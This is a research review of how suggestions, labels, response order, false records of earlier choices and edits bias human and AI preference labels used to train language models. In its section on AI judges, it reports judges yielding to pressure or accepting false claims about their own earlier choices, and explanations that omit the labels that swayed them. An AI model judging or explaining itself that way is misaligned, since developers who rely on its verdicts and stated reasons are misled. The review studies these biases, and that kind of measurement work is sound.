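Asking people for their own answer first can isolate anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, compares estimates made without AI with estimates made after seeing the AI's value. It treats movement toward that value as anchoring and counts new errors separately as automation bias. The distinction is useful because moving toward a suggestion improves an estimate when the suggestion is more accurate.

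Suggestions may also affect later work. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports that the bias from suggestions persisted in one dataset after experts stopped receiving them, but faded in another. If marked incumbents have similar effects, annotators might remain biased for a while after switching to pairwise comparisons with no marked incumbent.

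*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on useful information. The Google DeepMind team asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had researched each sentence, and different groups of raters saw different parts of its work. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence in its verdict.

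Without help, raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. When raters saw search results and quotations from web pages but no verdict, the figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. Only the first increase was statistically significant. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they were right at least 84% of the time where the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong.

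The gain from quotations alone must come mostly from information, since those raters saw no verdict to defer to. The harm from wrong verdicts seems to come more from deference, although bad reasoning can also persuade someone who is thinking carefully. Marking a response as current provides no evidence about its content, so the label could cause the harm of deference with little of the gain from information.

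Jain and colleagues tested the raters again after they had had more practice. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than having no help. Practice had evidently made raters need less help, but they could still be misled by the assistant.

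Whether a pull toward the suggested answer does harm depends on how good the suggestion is. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that output from a highly accurate parser made grammar labeling faster and more consistent without reducing its quality. Berzak and colleagues' parsers hadn't trained on the kind of text they were labeling, essays by learners of English, but labels on which both parsers agreed were still nearly as good as those that began with a human. Similarly, a shift toward the incumbent will do less damage if incumbents are usually better than challengers, but a developer collecting labels to find out which response is better can't assume they are.

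### Agreement without accuracy

Developers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign that labels are reliable. Agreement is informative when people reach the same answer independently, but much less so when they have all seen the same suggestion.

Suppose annotators label a series of yes-or-no questions. Working alone, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Now suppose a model suggests an answer to each question and is right 60% of the time. Each annotator accepts the model's answer without checking 80% of the time, and otherwise answers alone.

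| | Working alone | With the same suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 70% | 62% |
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 84% |
| A majority of five is right | 84% | 61% |

When an answer is already filled in, annotators agree with each other much more often but are less accurate. Majority voting stops helping because most annotators repeat each mistake the model makes. Hiring more annotators wouldn't solve the problem, since they would see the same suggestions.

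Real annotators also agree more when they start from the same filled-in answers. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 project in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they labeled from scratch, and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Some of that increase may reflect mistakes that the program helped them avoid. The agreement figures alone can't distinguish that benefit from annotators leaving the same program errors uncorrected.

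The same problem can inflate evaluations of AI models. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds labels the reference set lacks or misses labels it contains. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the equivalent comparison. Both scores rose because the models' suggestions had influenced the reference labels, not because the models had improved.

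If a developer asks annotators to review an AI judge's preferences and then tests the judge against the reviewed labels, the judge might seem to match human preferences closely because the annotators adopted its choices. A fair test needs labels from people who haven't seen the judge's choices.

Agreement between annotators is an even less reliable warning sign when the screen marks a response as the incumbent. In the invented rice example, marking the long answer as current raises its share of the vote from 27% to 35%. This splits the vote more evenly, so the chance that two annotators agree falls from about 61% to 55%. If the long answer's share had risen from 55% to 63% instead, agreement would have increased slightly. A developer watching only the agreement rate could therefore mistake the same eight-point shift for noisier labels in the first case and better labels in the second.

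## How stable preference labels are under changes of wording, order and record

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how presenting an AI response as the incumbent changes people's preference labels. Such an experiment would randomly mark one of two responses as current, default or previous, then compare people's labels with those for the same pair unmarked.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that gives an AI model two options, labels one as the status quo, and then moves the label to the other. If the model leans toward the labeled option both times, the option's content alone can't explain the preference. The options are courses of action in a decision problem, but the same design would work for annotators comparing two responses.

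The studies of people cover other parts of the question. In some, researchers tell people where a text came from. In others, they vary which response comes first, and in one, they tell participants which response they chose earlier. Each of these can make an answer the incumbent.

### The same texts under different labels

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used the right design for testing the effect of a label, but its labels marked texts as human or AI rather than as the incumbent. For each of three tasks, the researchers paired 200 human-written texts with versions by three AI models, making 600 pairs. Mechanical Turk workers judged which paragraph was more readable, which news summary was better, or which argument was more persuasive. Some workers saw the texts labeled "1" and "2", some saw them correctly labeled "Human Generated" and "AI Generated",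 and some saw those last two labels swapped. Three workers judged each pair in each condition, and nobody took part in two conditions of the same task.

| Task | Chose the human text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarizing | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The abstract reports a preference of over 30% for the "Human Generated" label, but that appears to be a relative increase. In percentage points, correct labels raised the human text's share by about 15 or 16, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22. These shifts are between 0.6 and 1.0 in log-odds, compared with the 0.27 to 0.62 that Xiao and colleagues found when they called an investment the status quo.

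The unlabeled condition didn't entirely remove the labels' influence, because workers had to guess which text was human before choosing. But their guesses were little better than chance, so any preference for the text they took to be human would mostly have canceled out in the averages.

A two-word label changed a substantial share of these workers' choices, even though they had no stake in either text and could read both. Labeling an answer "current" would probably have a smaller effect, because many people already have opinions about AI writing but few have opinions about whether current answers are better than proposed ones. We also can't tell from this experiment whether the label would make people favor the current answer or the proposed one.

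### An old model against a new one

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users were used to. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option about a day later. The protesters knew which model was the incumbent, so their complaints could reflect a preference for GPT-4o's answers, attachment to the model, or both.

Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran a blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on topics such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. The models answered as "Model A" and "Model B", with the names assigned at random each time. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie.

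Leaving out ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of roughly 774 conversations, which the company called a clear preference. But if evaluators had no overall preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, even treating every conversation as independent. The topics may also have helped GPT-4o, because the company chose ones that would bring out a model's personality and left out technical questions.

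An anonymous developer also built a public site for blind comparisons of the two models. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence about users in general, because people who were surprised by their result may have been more likely to post it. The developer also told both models to write short answers without formatting, since users could otherwise easily tell them apart, but this removed some of the differences in style that users were complaining about.

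The difference between the near-even blind votes and the anger online does not establish status quo bias, because the two groups differed in other ways. The angriest users chose to speak up, and many had used GPT-4o for months as a companion or creative partner, while Surge AI's evaluators were paid to hold new conversations. To measure an incumbent shift, the company would have needed a second group of comparable evaluators who read the same responses and knew which model was older.

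### The response that comes first

The largest order effect comes from Copilot Arena, a coding assistant that shows programmers two AI code suggestions, one above the other. The software randomly chooses which model's suggestion goes on top, so if order had no effect, about half of the accepted suggestions would come from the top. In 2024, Arena, which ranks AI models by people's votes, reported that 82% did, a shift of about 1.5 in log-odds and larger than any that Zhu and colleagues found.

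Programmers see the top suggestion first, and they accept it with Tab, the same key that accepts a suggestion in ordinary coding tools. Accepting the bottom suggestion takes Shift and Tab together, according to *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Neither suggestion is strictly a default, because a programmer who keeps typing gets neither. But accepting the top one is easier and more familiar, so we can't tell from the 82% how much seeing a response first matters on its own.

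Arena argued that people were reading the suggestions because they took a median of seven seconds to accept one. That doesn't show that they read both, though it is enough time to read a short one. The results for individual models suggest that many didn't compare the two closely. Programmers accepted suggestions from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.4% of the time when they appeared at the bottom, and those from Google's Gemini Flash 12.8% of the time. When the suggestions appeared at the top, the rates were 86.7% and 85%. If moving to the top had raised Claude's log-odds of acceptance as much as Gemini's, Claude's rate there would have been about 92%. Quality seems to have mattered mainly for suggestions at the bottom, which had to overcome programmers' tendency to accept the top one.

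Randomizing the order gives each model an equal share of top positions, but it doesn't restore the information lost to the order effect. Suppose one model would win 62% of comparisons without an order effect. If the top position adds 1.5 to the log-odds of winning, that model will win only about 57% when the order is random.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses only the Copilot Arena votes in which the programmer accepted the second suggestion. This removes votes from people who pressed Tab without looking further. At the rates in Arena's report, it would also discard about four votes in five, and the remaining votes would overrepresent pairs in which the second suggestion was clearly better.

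Paid annotators seem to show much smaller order effects, and not always in the same direction. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that annotators favored the second response, and suggest that it may have left a stronger impression or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. In their later HelpSteer3 data, the average preference was almost exactly neutral between the first and second responses. These annotators had to grade both responses, whereas a programmer mid-task just wants working code. A vote collected during real work is therefore not necessarily a better measure of quality than one from a labeling project.

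### A response recorded as one's own choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when a screen misreports their earlier choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from an Anthropic dataset. After ten of the 20 comparisons, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one the person had just rejected.

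Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice such a swap, and they first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. In 91% of Wu's 200 swaps, the annotators reported nothing wrong, and 39 of the 50 annotators missed all four of their swaps. One had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped response said that Lucifer was a planet, and the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate."

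That doesn't mean people adopted the false choice in 91% of cases. Wu had AI models compare each written reason with the two responses, then checked the results:

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 21.0% |
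| Wrote something too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

People clearly argued for the response they had rejected in only about a fifth of the swaps. Those whose reasons fit their original choice may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterward.

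Many of the pairs were probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The page also showed just one response, with no letter to identify it. Professional tools often keep both responses in view, and annotators using them would probably notice more swaps.

The result suggests that most annotators who see a false message such as "you chose this answer earlier" will not dispute it. A display error could therefore go unnoticed in tools that ask annotators to confirm or revise old labels. The swaps in the experiment didn't corrupt any labels, because participants had already clicked on the response they preferred.

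Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment can't show whether the false record would have changed a second choice. An annotator might accept that they had picked the long rice answer and still pick the short one the second time. Wu cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about people's choices between faces affected their later choices, so some effect is plausible. But people who hardly remember what they chose may also have little commitment to it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pair again and randomly telling them that they had picked one response, that they had picked the other, or nothing.

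### Changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's labels. Their annotators watched a vehicle take two short paths across a grid and said which path was better, rather than comparing chatbot answers. The vehicle lost points for moving and earned them for reaching a destination.

Someone who knows the scoring rules can still judge a path by different standards. One standard adds up the points the vehicle earned on the route segment shown. Another measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. These standards can favor different paths, because a vehicle may have made every right turn without yet reaching the prize, while another has collected a coin by driving the wrong way. On a grid with random events, the researchers also used expected outcome, which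 takes into account the points earned so far and how promising the vehicle's final position is.

The researchers tried to move people toward one of these standards by displaying each path's score on it, training people to use it, or changing the wording of the question. They then checked whether people's labels fit the standard better than a control group's, and whether a reward model trained on the labels led to better driving.

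| What changed | Intended standard | People, changed and control | Labels moved toward the standard | Better driving after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Points earned | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Score displayed | Quality of decisions | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the same task | Points earned | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training on the same task | Quality of decisions | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
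| Training on another task | Points earned | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on another task | Quality of decisions | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Question wording | Points earned | 9 and 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Question wording | Quality of decisions | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question wording, random events | Expected outcome | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question wording, random events | Quality of decisions | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

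The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people judge slightly more by points earned. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. On the grid with random events, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to the expected outcome, but it significantly moved labels toward the quality of decisions instead. Developers who reword a question therefore have to test the effect.

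The wording results are also less certain than their p-values indicate. The tests compared individual labels, but each person gave dozens, so one or two unusual people in a group of nine could affect many labels.

None of this demonstrates a bias, because a question about immediate outcomes means something different from a question about preference, and a careful annotator should sometimes answer them differently. The answer to "Is the new response better?" should also sometimes differ when the annotator takes it to mean better by enough to justify a change. The three standards matter less for a single chatbot answer, which has no later moves to consider. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for longer tasks.

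The displayed scores are more relevant to an incumbent label because they changed the annotators' labels even though nobody told the annotators to use them. But unlike the word "current", the scores were accurate information about what the annotators were judging.

### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

Annotators' judgments can also change when the text in front of them doesn't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before they worry about how to combine different people's labels. They sort annotators' answers by how much of a preference lies behind them:

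- If the preference is absent, the person answers only because the task demands it, and may answer differently next time.
- If it is constructed, the person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording.
- If it is genuine, it stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

They also count some answers as measurement errors, for example when someone misreads the task.

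The researchers looked for these patterns in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same person had given an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as absent preferences, 14 as constructed, four as errors and one as genuine but unsettled.

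These proportions apply only to cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings lack a preference. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, since a person might score a plain greeting lower when a rival model's greeting is friendlier. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear, because the paper reports 19.9% in its main results and about 55% in an appendix, even though both figures use the same cutoffs for which prompts count as similar and which scores count as different.

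In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the researchers examined three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rate, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

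The paper's most prominent result is that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five people and called a prompt harmful or harmless depending on which side of 50 most of the panel's scores fell. In the appendix, however, panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on only 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, which suggests that the headline figure combines them, although only the 17 changes came from removing inconsistent annotators.

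The consistency measure can also understate how consistent careful raters are. It is based on how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who rates a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high will look less consistent than someone who rates both near 100. The consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and part of that gap may come from people who were strict about a whole theme rather than careful about each prompt.

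The distinction between kinds of preference is still useful because an incumbent label should most influence annotators whose preferences are absent or constructed. A developer could test this by asking annotators to judge some pairs twice without the label, then checking whether those who changed their answers are also the ones the label influences most. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost of a labeling project.

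An annotator's state could also make their labels drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress changes what people reward, and that averaging across annotators won't remove the change if many of them work under the same conditions. They suggest ways to test this but report no measurements.

### AI judges

Developers can't avoid these problems just by replacing annotators with AI judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), researchers asked eight AI models to compare pairs of responses, then asked again with the order swapped. On average, 31.4% of the verdicts were inconsistent.

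Labels can affect AI judges too. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports a test in which one response was labeled as new, from 2025, and the other as old, from 1950. Switching the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose a response by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing. For Gemini, the changes were 16 and 4 points. Both models favored the response labeled new, the opposite of status quo bias. The 1950 date may explain much of this, since it makes an answer seem badly out of date. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same preference for responses labeled new, and the judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels.

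Model names have had mixed effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), a score for Claude's texts fell from 60% under Claude's name to about 18% under Gemini's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that showing eight judges the true names of the models hardly changed how much they favored their own answers to 200 medical questions. When a judge already favors the style of its own answers, true names may add little to that preference, but false names can work against it.

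Wu also told 15 AI judges that they had chosen the response they had rejected. When their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When Wu had the judges give only their choice, acceptance rose significantly for four of them, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu reported the choice correctly but pressed the judges to reconsider, the typical judge gave in 91.4% of the time. AI judges can reread the conversation, while Wu's human annotators had to rely on memory, so the two tests don't measure the same ability.

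### Which evidence comes closest

The best substitute for a direct test would use human judges, keep the texts the same, change only the label and include a blind comparison. Zhu and colleagues' experiment does all of this, but its label doesn't mark an option as the incumbent. Copilot Arena is the next best substitute because it randomly gave one of two AI suggestions an advantage that incumbents often have. Wu's experiment concerns another such advantage but ranks lower because it didn't measure a second choice.

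| Closeness | Evidence | Connection to an incumbent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zhu and colleagues | People know the source of each text | A label such as "current" |
| 2 | Arena | One suggestion comes first and is easier to accept | A label, and a way to separate order from effort |
| 3 | Wu, human annotators | People believe they chose the response earlier | A second choice |
| 4 | Surge AI | The older model competes with its replacement | A group that knows which is which |
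| 5 | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | The screen shows extra information or asks a different question | AI responses, and an incumbent |
| 6 | Ghafouri and colleagues | Unstable judgments may be easier for a label to shift | A choice between two responses, and an incumbent |
| 7 | *The Silent Judge* | One response is labeled old and the other new | Human judges |

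## Edits used as preference labels

A developer can get a preference label from an edit, without asking anyone to compare two responses. When an annotator edits a response, the developer records the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected, assuming that people edit a text to improve it. If an annotator cuts the long rice answer from six paragraphs to two, the developer records the two-paragraph version as preferred.

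Meta used edits as preference labels for Llama 3 in 2024. Annotators picked the better of two responses, and some of them then improved it by rewriting it or telling the model what to fix. Meta ranked the edited version above the chosen response, and the chosen response above the rejected one. This ranking yields three preference pairs, but annotators had compared only the two original responses. Meta inferred the other two preferences.

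Chalkidis found that the largest developers' later documents describe data collection in much less detail, so it is unclear whether they still use edits this way. In more recent public work, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia turned edits into preference pairs (*HelpSteer3*, 2025). Jeong, Byun and colleagues instead trained models to imitate edited medical summaries (*Actionable Feedback*, 2026).

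A good argument for labels based on edits is that they show which details the annotator wanted changed. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) point out in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that two separately written responses can differ in many ways and still share the same faults, so a choice between them reveals little about what the annotator wanted. An edited text differs from its original only where the editor changed it, so if an annotator corrects one storage time in the rice answer, the label is about that storage time.

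The draft is the incumbent in this arrangement. As with the suggested emails in Cohere's guide, changing even one word is recorded as a preference against the draft, and leaving it unchanged may be recorded as a preference for it. Either label can be wrong.

### The editor's verdict and a blind reader's

Chakrabarty and colleagues hired 18 writers trained in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. After editing a paragraph, the writer scored the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. The researchers hoped that scoring would also motivate the writers by showing them their improvements. That makes the scores a poor check on whether the text improved, because a writer who scored both versions the same would be admitting that the edit had achieved nothing. The edited version is also partly the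 writer's own, and people tend to favor what belongs to them.

The writers edited even paragraphs they scored highly. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each writer scored, paragraphs with an initial score of 2 received an average of 10.2 edits, and those with an initial score of 10 received 2.4. A developer who recorded every edited version as better would have marked the original as worse in both cases.

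As an independent check, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph: the unedited text, a version edited by another writer, and a version edited by an AI model. The researchers shuffled the versions and didn't explain how they differed, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before. Three writers ranked each of 200 sets, giving 600 rankings. The version edited by a writer came first 65% of the time, and the unedited version came last 60% of the time.

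The average ranks narrow down how often the edited version beat the original, which these figures don't give directly. They imply that the writer-edited version came second about 20% of the time and last about 15%, and that the original came first about 9% of the time. The edited version beat the original whenever it came first, or came second and the original didn't come first. It therefore won between 76% and 85% of the rankings, whereas an edit label would have recorded a win in all of them.

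Professional editing usually improved the text, but readers who didn't know which version had been edited preferred the original in roughly one case in five. Some of that is a difference in taste, since the readers agreed only moderately with one another. Some may come from the change of task, because people can weigh a text's qualities differently when editing than when choosing between versions.

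The test may also make the edits look better than they are. The readers came from the same group as the editors, and the researchers had trained all of them to look for the same seven faults, such as clichés and overwrought prose. Readers without that training might have liked some of the phrases that the editors cut.

### When editors save themselves work

The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study decided what to change. For HelpSteer3, Nvidia had three to five people write feedback on each response and a different group edit it according to that feedback. Nvidia left out responses that most of the feedback writers had called perfectly helpful, which needed no editing, or not helpful at all, which needed a complete rewrite.

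In the early rounds, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought necessary. The researchers had these tasks redone, so 3,274 responses have two edited versions each.

| Version | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| Original | 1,717 |
| Edit that ignored the feedback | 1,595 |
| Edit that followed the feedback | 1,749 |

Both kinds of edit started from the same originals, so the gap between them can't come from one group getting wordier drafts. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors left to their own judgment shortened responses because deleting text is easier than writing it. When the team examined cases where editors disagreed with the feedback, the people who wrote the feedback were right much more often than the editors. Editors had a reason to overlook serious problems, since they would have had to fix them.

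If Nvidia had accepted the first round of edits as preference labels, its reward model could have learned to favor shorter responses partly because editors wanted to finish sooner. However, the edits shortened responses by only about 7% on average, and they varied widely, with some making responses shorter and others making them longer.

In the larger set of 14,461 responses that Nvidia used as examples of good editing, edits lengthened answers to coding questions by an average of 782 characters, or about a third. Editors probably added comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. Answers in languages other than English shrank by an average of 91 characters. Labels made from these edits could train a reward model to give higher scores to longer answers about code and to shorter ones in French or Korean. That would be a bias if the people using those answers didn't share these preferences.

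### A model that copied the original

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to edit responses by imitating the human edits. It returned the original unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the feedback pointed out clear problems. None of the human editors had done this, so the model didn't learn it by imitating editors who left drafts unchanged.

The researchers suspect that the training method was responsible. It trains the model to predict each word, or piece of a word, in the edited text. Human editors keep most of the original wording, so a model can predict most of the edited text correctly by copying the original. A trained model can therefore favor the existing text even if no annotator did.

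To correct this, the researchers built preference pairs that ranked a good edit above either an unchanged copy of the original or an edit that did not follow the feedback. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train the editing model with reinforcement learning. After this training, the editing model no longer copied whole responses.

The unchanged original was labeled the worse response in every comparison that included it, and the researchers had already removed the responses that most people considered perfect. The reward model's training data therefore had no examples in which leaving the text alone was the right decision. After reinforcement learning, the average length of edited responses on one benchmark grew from 2,284 characters to 2,614. Scores rose slightly on two benchmarks and fell slightly on a third, so the gain in quality was less clear than the increase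 in length.

A small blind test gives some idea of how often AI edits improve a response. Nvidia's in-house annotators compared ordinary responses with those from a more elaborate version of the system, which edited several drafts and picked the best result. Of 44 usable comparisons, 16 favored the edited response, 7 favored the ordinary one, and 21 rated them about the same. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Labeling every edited response as better would have overstated the improvement considerably.

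### Demonstrations, preferences and costs

A developer can learn from the same edit in several ways. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three of them for products such as writing assistants, where users edit the model's drafts for their own purposes.

| Use of the edit | What the model learns | Effect of an untouched draft |
|---|---|---|
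| Demonstration | To imitate the final text | Teaches the model to repeat the draft |
| Preference | To make the edited text more probable relative to the draft | None |
| Cost | To avoid drafts that need a lot of editing | Counts as a perfect draft |

An edit can be used as a demonstration, a preference label or a penalty on the draft, and each use requires a different assumption about the user. The edited text makes a poor demonstration when users fix one problem and leave three. A preference label requires only that the edited text be better than the draft. A penalty based on how much text the user changed can also be misleading, because deleting a paragraph of pleasantries adds a larger penalty than correcting a dangerous number.

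Misra and colleagues tested the first two uses with simulated users. An AI model played a user with hidden preferences about style, such as liking bullet points or emojis, and edited summaries and emails that a smaller model had written. A thorough user edited each draft to satisfy every preference, while a partial user edited for only some of them each time. The researchers trained models on these edits, then measured how much a thorough user changed the trained models' new drafts relative to their length, so lower numbers are better.

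| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, demonstrations helped a great deal when the edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial, as the researchers' theory predicted. Preference labels worked equally well for emails whether users edited thoroughly or partially, but for summaries with thorough edits, they produced a model whose drafts needed more editing than the untrained model's. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

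The simulated users had no reason to save effort and no attachment to a draft, so the experiment can compare training methods but can't show how people's reluctance to edit would affect the labels.

### When cutting is easier than adding

The mathematical part of the paper is more useful on that question. To justify treating edits as preference labels, Misra and colleagues assume that users follow what they call the balance equation:

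q(y′|x,y) / q(y|x,y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are two possible responses. The term q(y′|x,y) is the chance that a user who gets y as a draft will edit it into y′, and π*(y|x) is the chance that an ideal model would write y. Ideal here means that the model keeps the expected amount of editing low without moving too far from the model that wrote the drafts.

Suppose the ideal model would write the short rice answer twice as often as the long one. Under the balance equation, users must then be twice as likely to shorten the long answer into the short one as to expand the short one into the long one. The equation relates people's edits to the quality of the responses, as the Bradley–Terry model does for their choices.

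To see what labels result, take all the recorded pairs that contain both answers. The short answer wins if the model drafted the long one and the user cut it. It loses if the model drafted the short one and the user expanded it. If d is the chance that the model drafts each answer, then:

P(short wins) = d(long) × q(short|long) / [d(long) × q(short|long) + d(short) × q(long|short)]

When the balance equation holds, the short answer's log-odds of winning depend only on how much less editing it needs than the long answer. The labels then meet the Bradley–Terry assumption, and DPO can use them.

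We can also use this formula to work out what reluctance to edit would do. Suppose the two answers are equally good and the model drafts each 1,000 times.

| Users | Long drafts cut | Short drafts expanded | Short answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to edit | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Equally reluctant to cut and to add | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Three times as likely to cut as to add | 300 | 100 | 75% |

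If users are equally reluctant to cut and to add, and so make a tenth as many edits of each kind, the developer gets a tenth as many pairs but the same result. If cutting is three times as likely as adding, the short answer wins 300 of 400 pairs, or 75%, even though it is no better. A reward model fitted to these pairs would score the short answer about 1.1 higher, since ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The long answer would have to be better by that amount to score equally.

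Nobody knows the true ratio for any real product. The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study made more than twice as many deletions as insertions (18% of edits against 8%), but AI prose is often wordy, and readers in blind comparisons usually preferred the edited versions. The counts therefore can't show whether writers cut text because cutting was easier or because it improved the writing. Nvidia's comparison of two edits to the same response is better evidence that ease matters, but it doesn't give a ratio either.

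The balance equation has another problem when the model writes one kind of answer more often than the other. Suppose it drafts 800 long answers and 200 equally good short ones, and users change 30% of each into the other kind. They shorten 240 long answers and expand 60 short ones, so the short answer wins 80% of the pairs. Users showed no preference for either length, and the short answer wins more often only because there were more long drafts to shorten.

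The equation avoids this result only by assuming that users compensate for it. The ideal model stays close to the original, so if the two answers need equal amounts of editing, it would also write the long answer four times as often as the short one. Users would therefore have to be four times as likely to expand a short draft as to cut a long one. It's hard to see why they would be, since a user editing a single draft doesn't know how often the model writes long ones. The paper's worked example avoids this problem because it treats every response as an equally likely draft.

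A developer also can't check the equation directly on ordinary records, because long texts almost never recur word for word and the data will rarely contain one user changing y to y′ and another changing y′ to y. The developer could instead take responses of known quality, make one version of each with a useful sentence removed and another with a useless sentence added, and compare how often editors fix each kind of flaw.

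### Untouched drafts

A user who sends a chatbot's email unchanged may have liked it, decided it wasn't worth fixing, or not read it. The record is the same in all three cases.

Suppose two companies each find that users leave 85% of drafts untouched. At the first company, 85% of the drafts are good and users fix all the rest. At the second, only 70% are good, and users fix half of the rest. About 18% of the second company's untouched drafts (15 of every 85) are therefore ones the user would have preferred to change. Neither company can tell from the editing rate which situation it is in.

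When a user leaves a draft unchanged, the harm depends on how the developer uses the record. In a preference pair, the draft and the final text are identical, so the pair gives DPO no training signal. Discarding such pairs adds no false labels, but it limits the preference data to drafts that users edited. If users mostly fix small problems that are quick to correct, most of the labels will be about those problems.

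Edits can do more damage when a system imitates the final texts or treats the amount of editing as a penalty than when it uses edits as preference labels. A model that imitates final texts will learn to repeat the mediocre drafts people left unedited along with the good ones. A system that penalizes editing will give both a perfect score. Misra and colleagues define the ideal model by how little people edit its drafts, so a model could appear to improve by writing drafts whose faults are tedious to correct or hard to notice.

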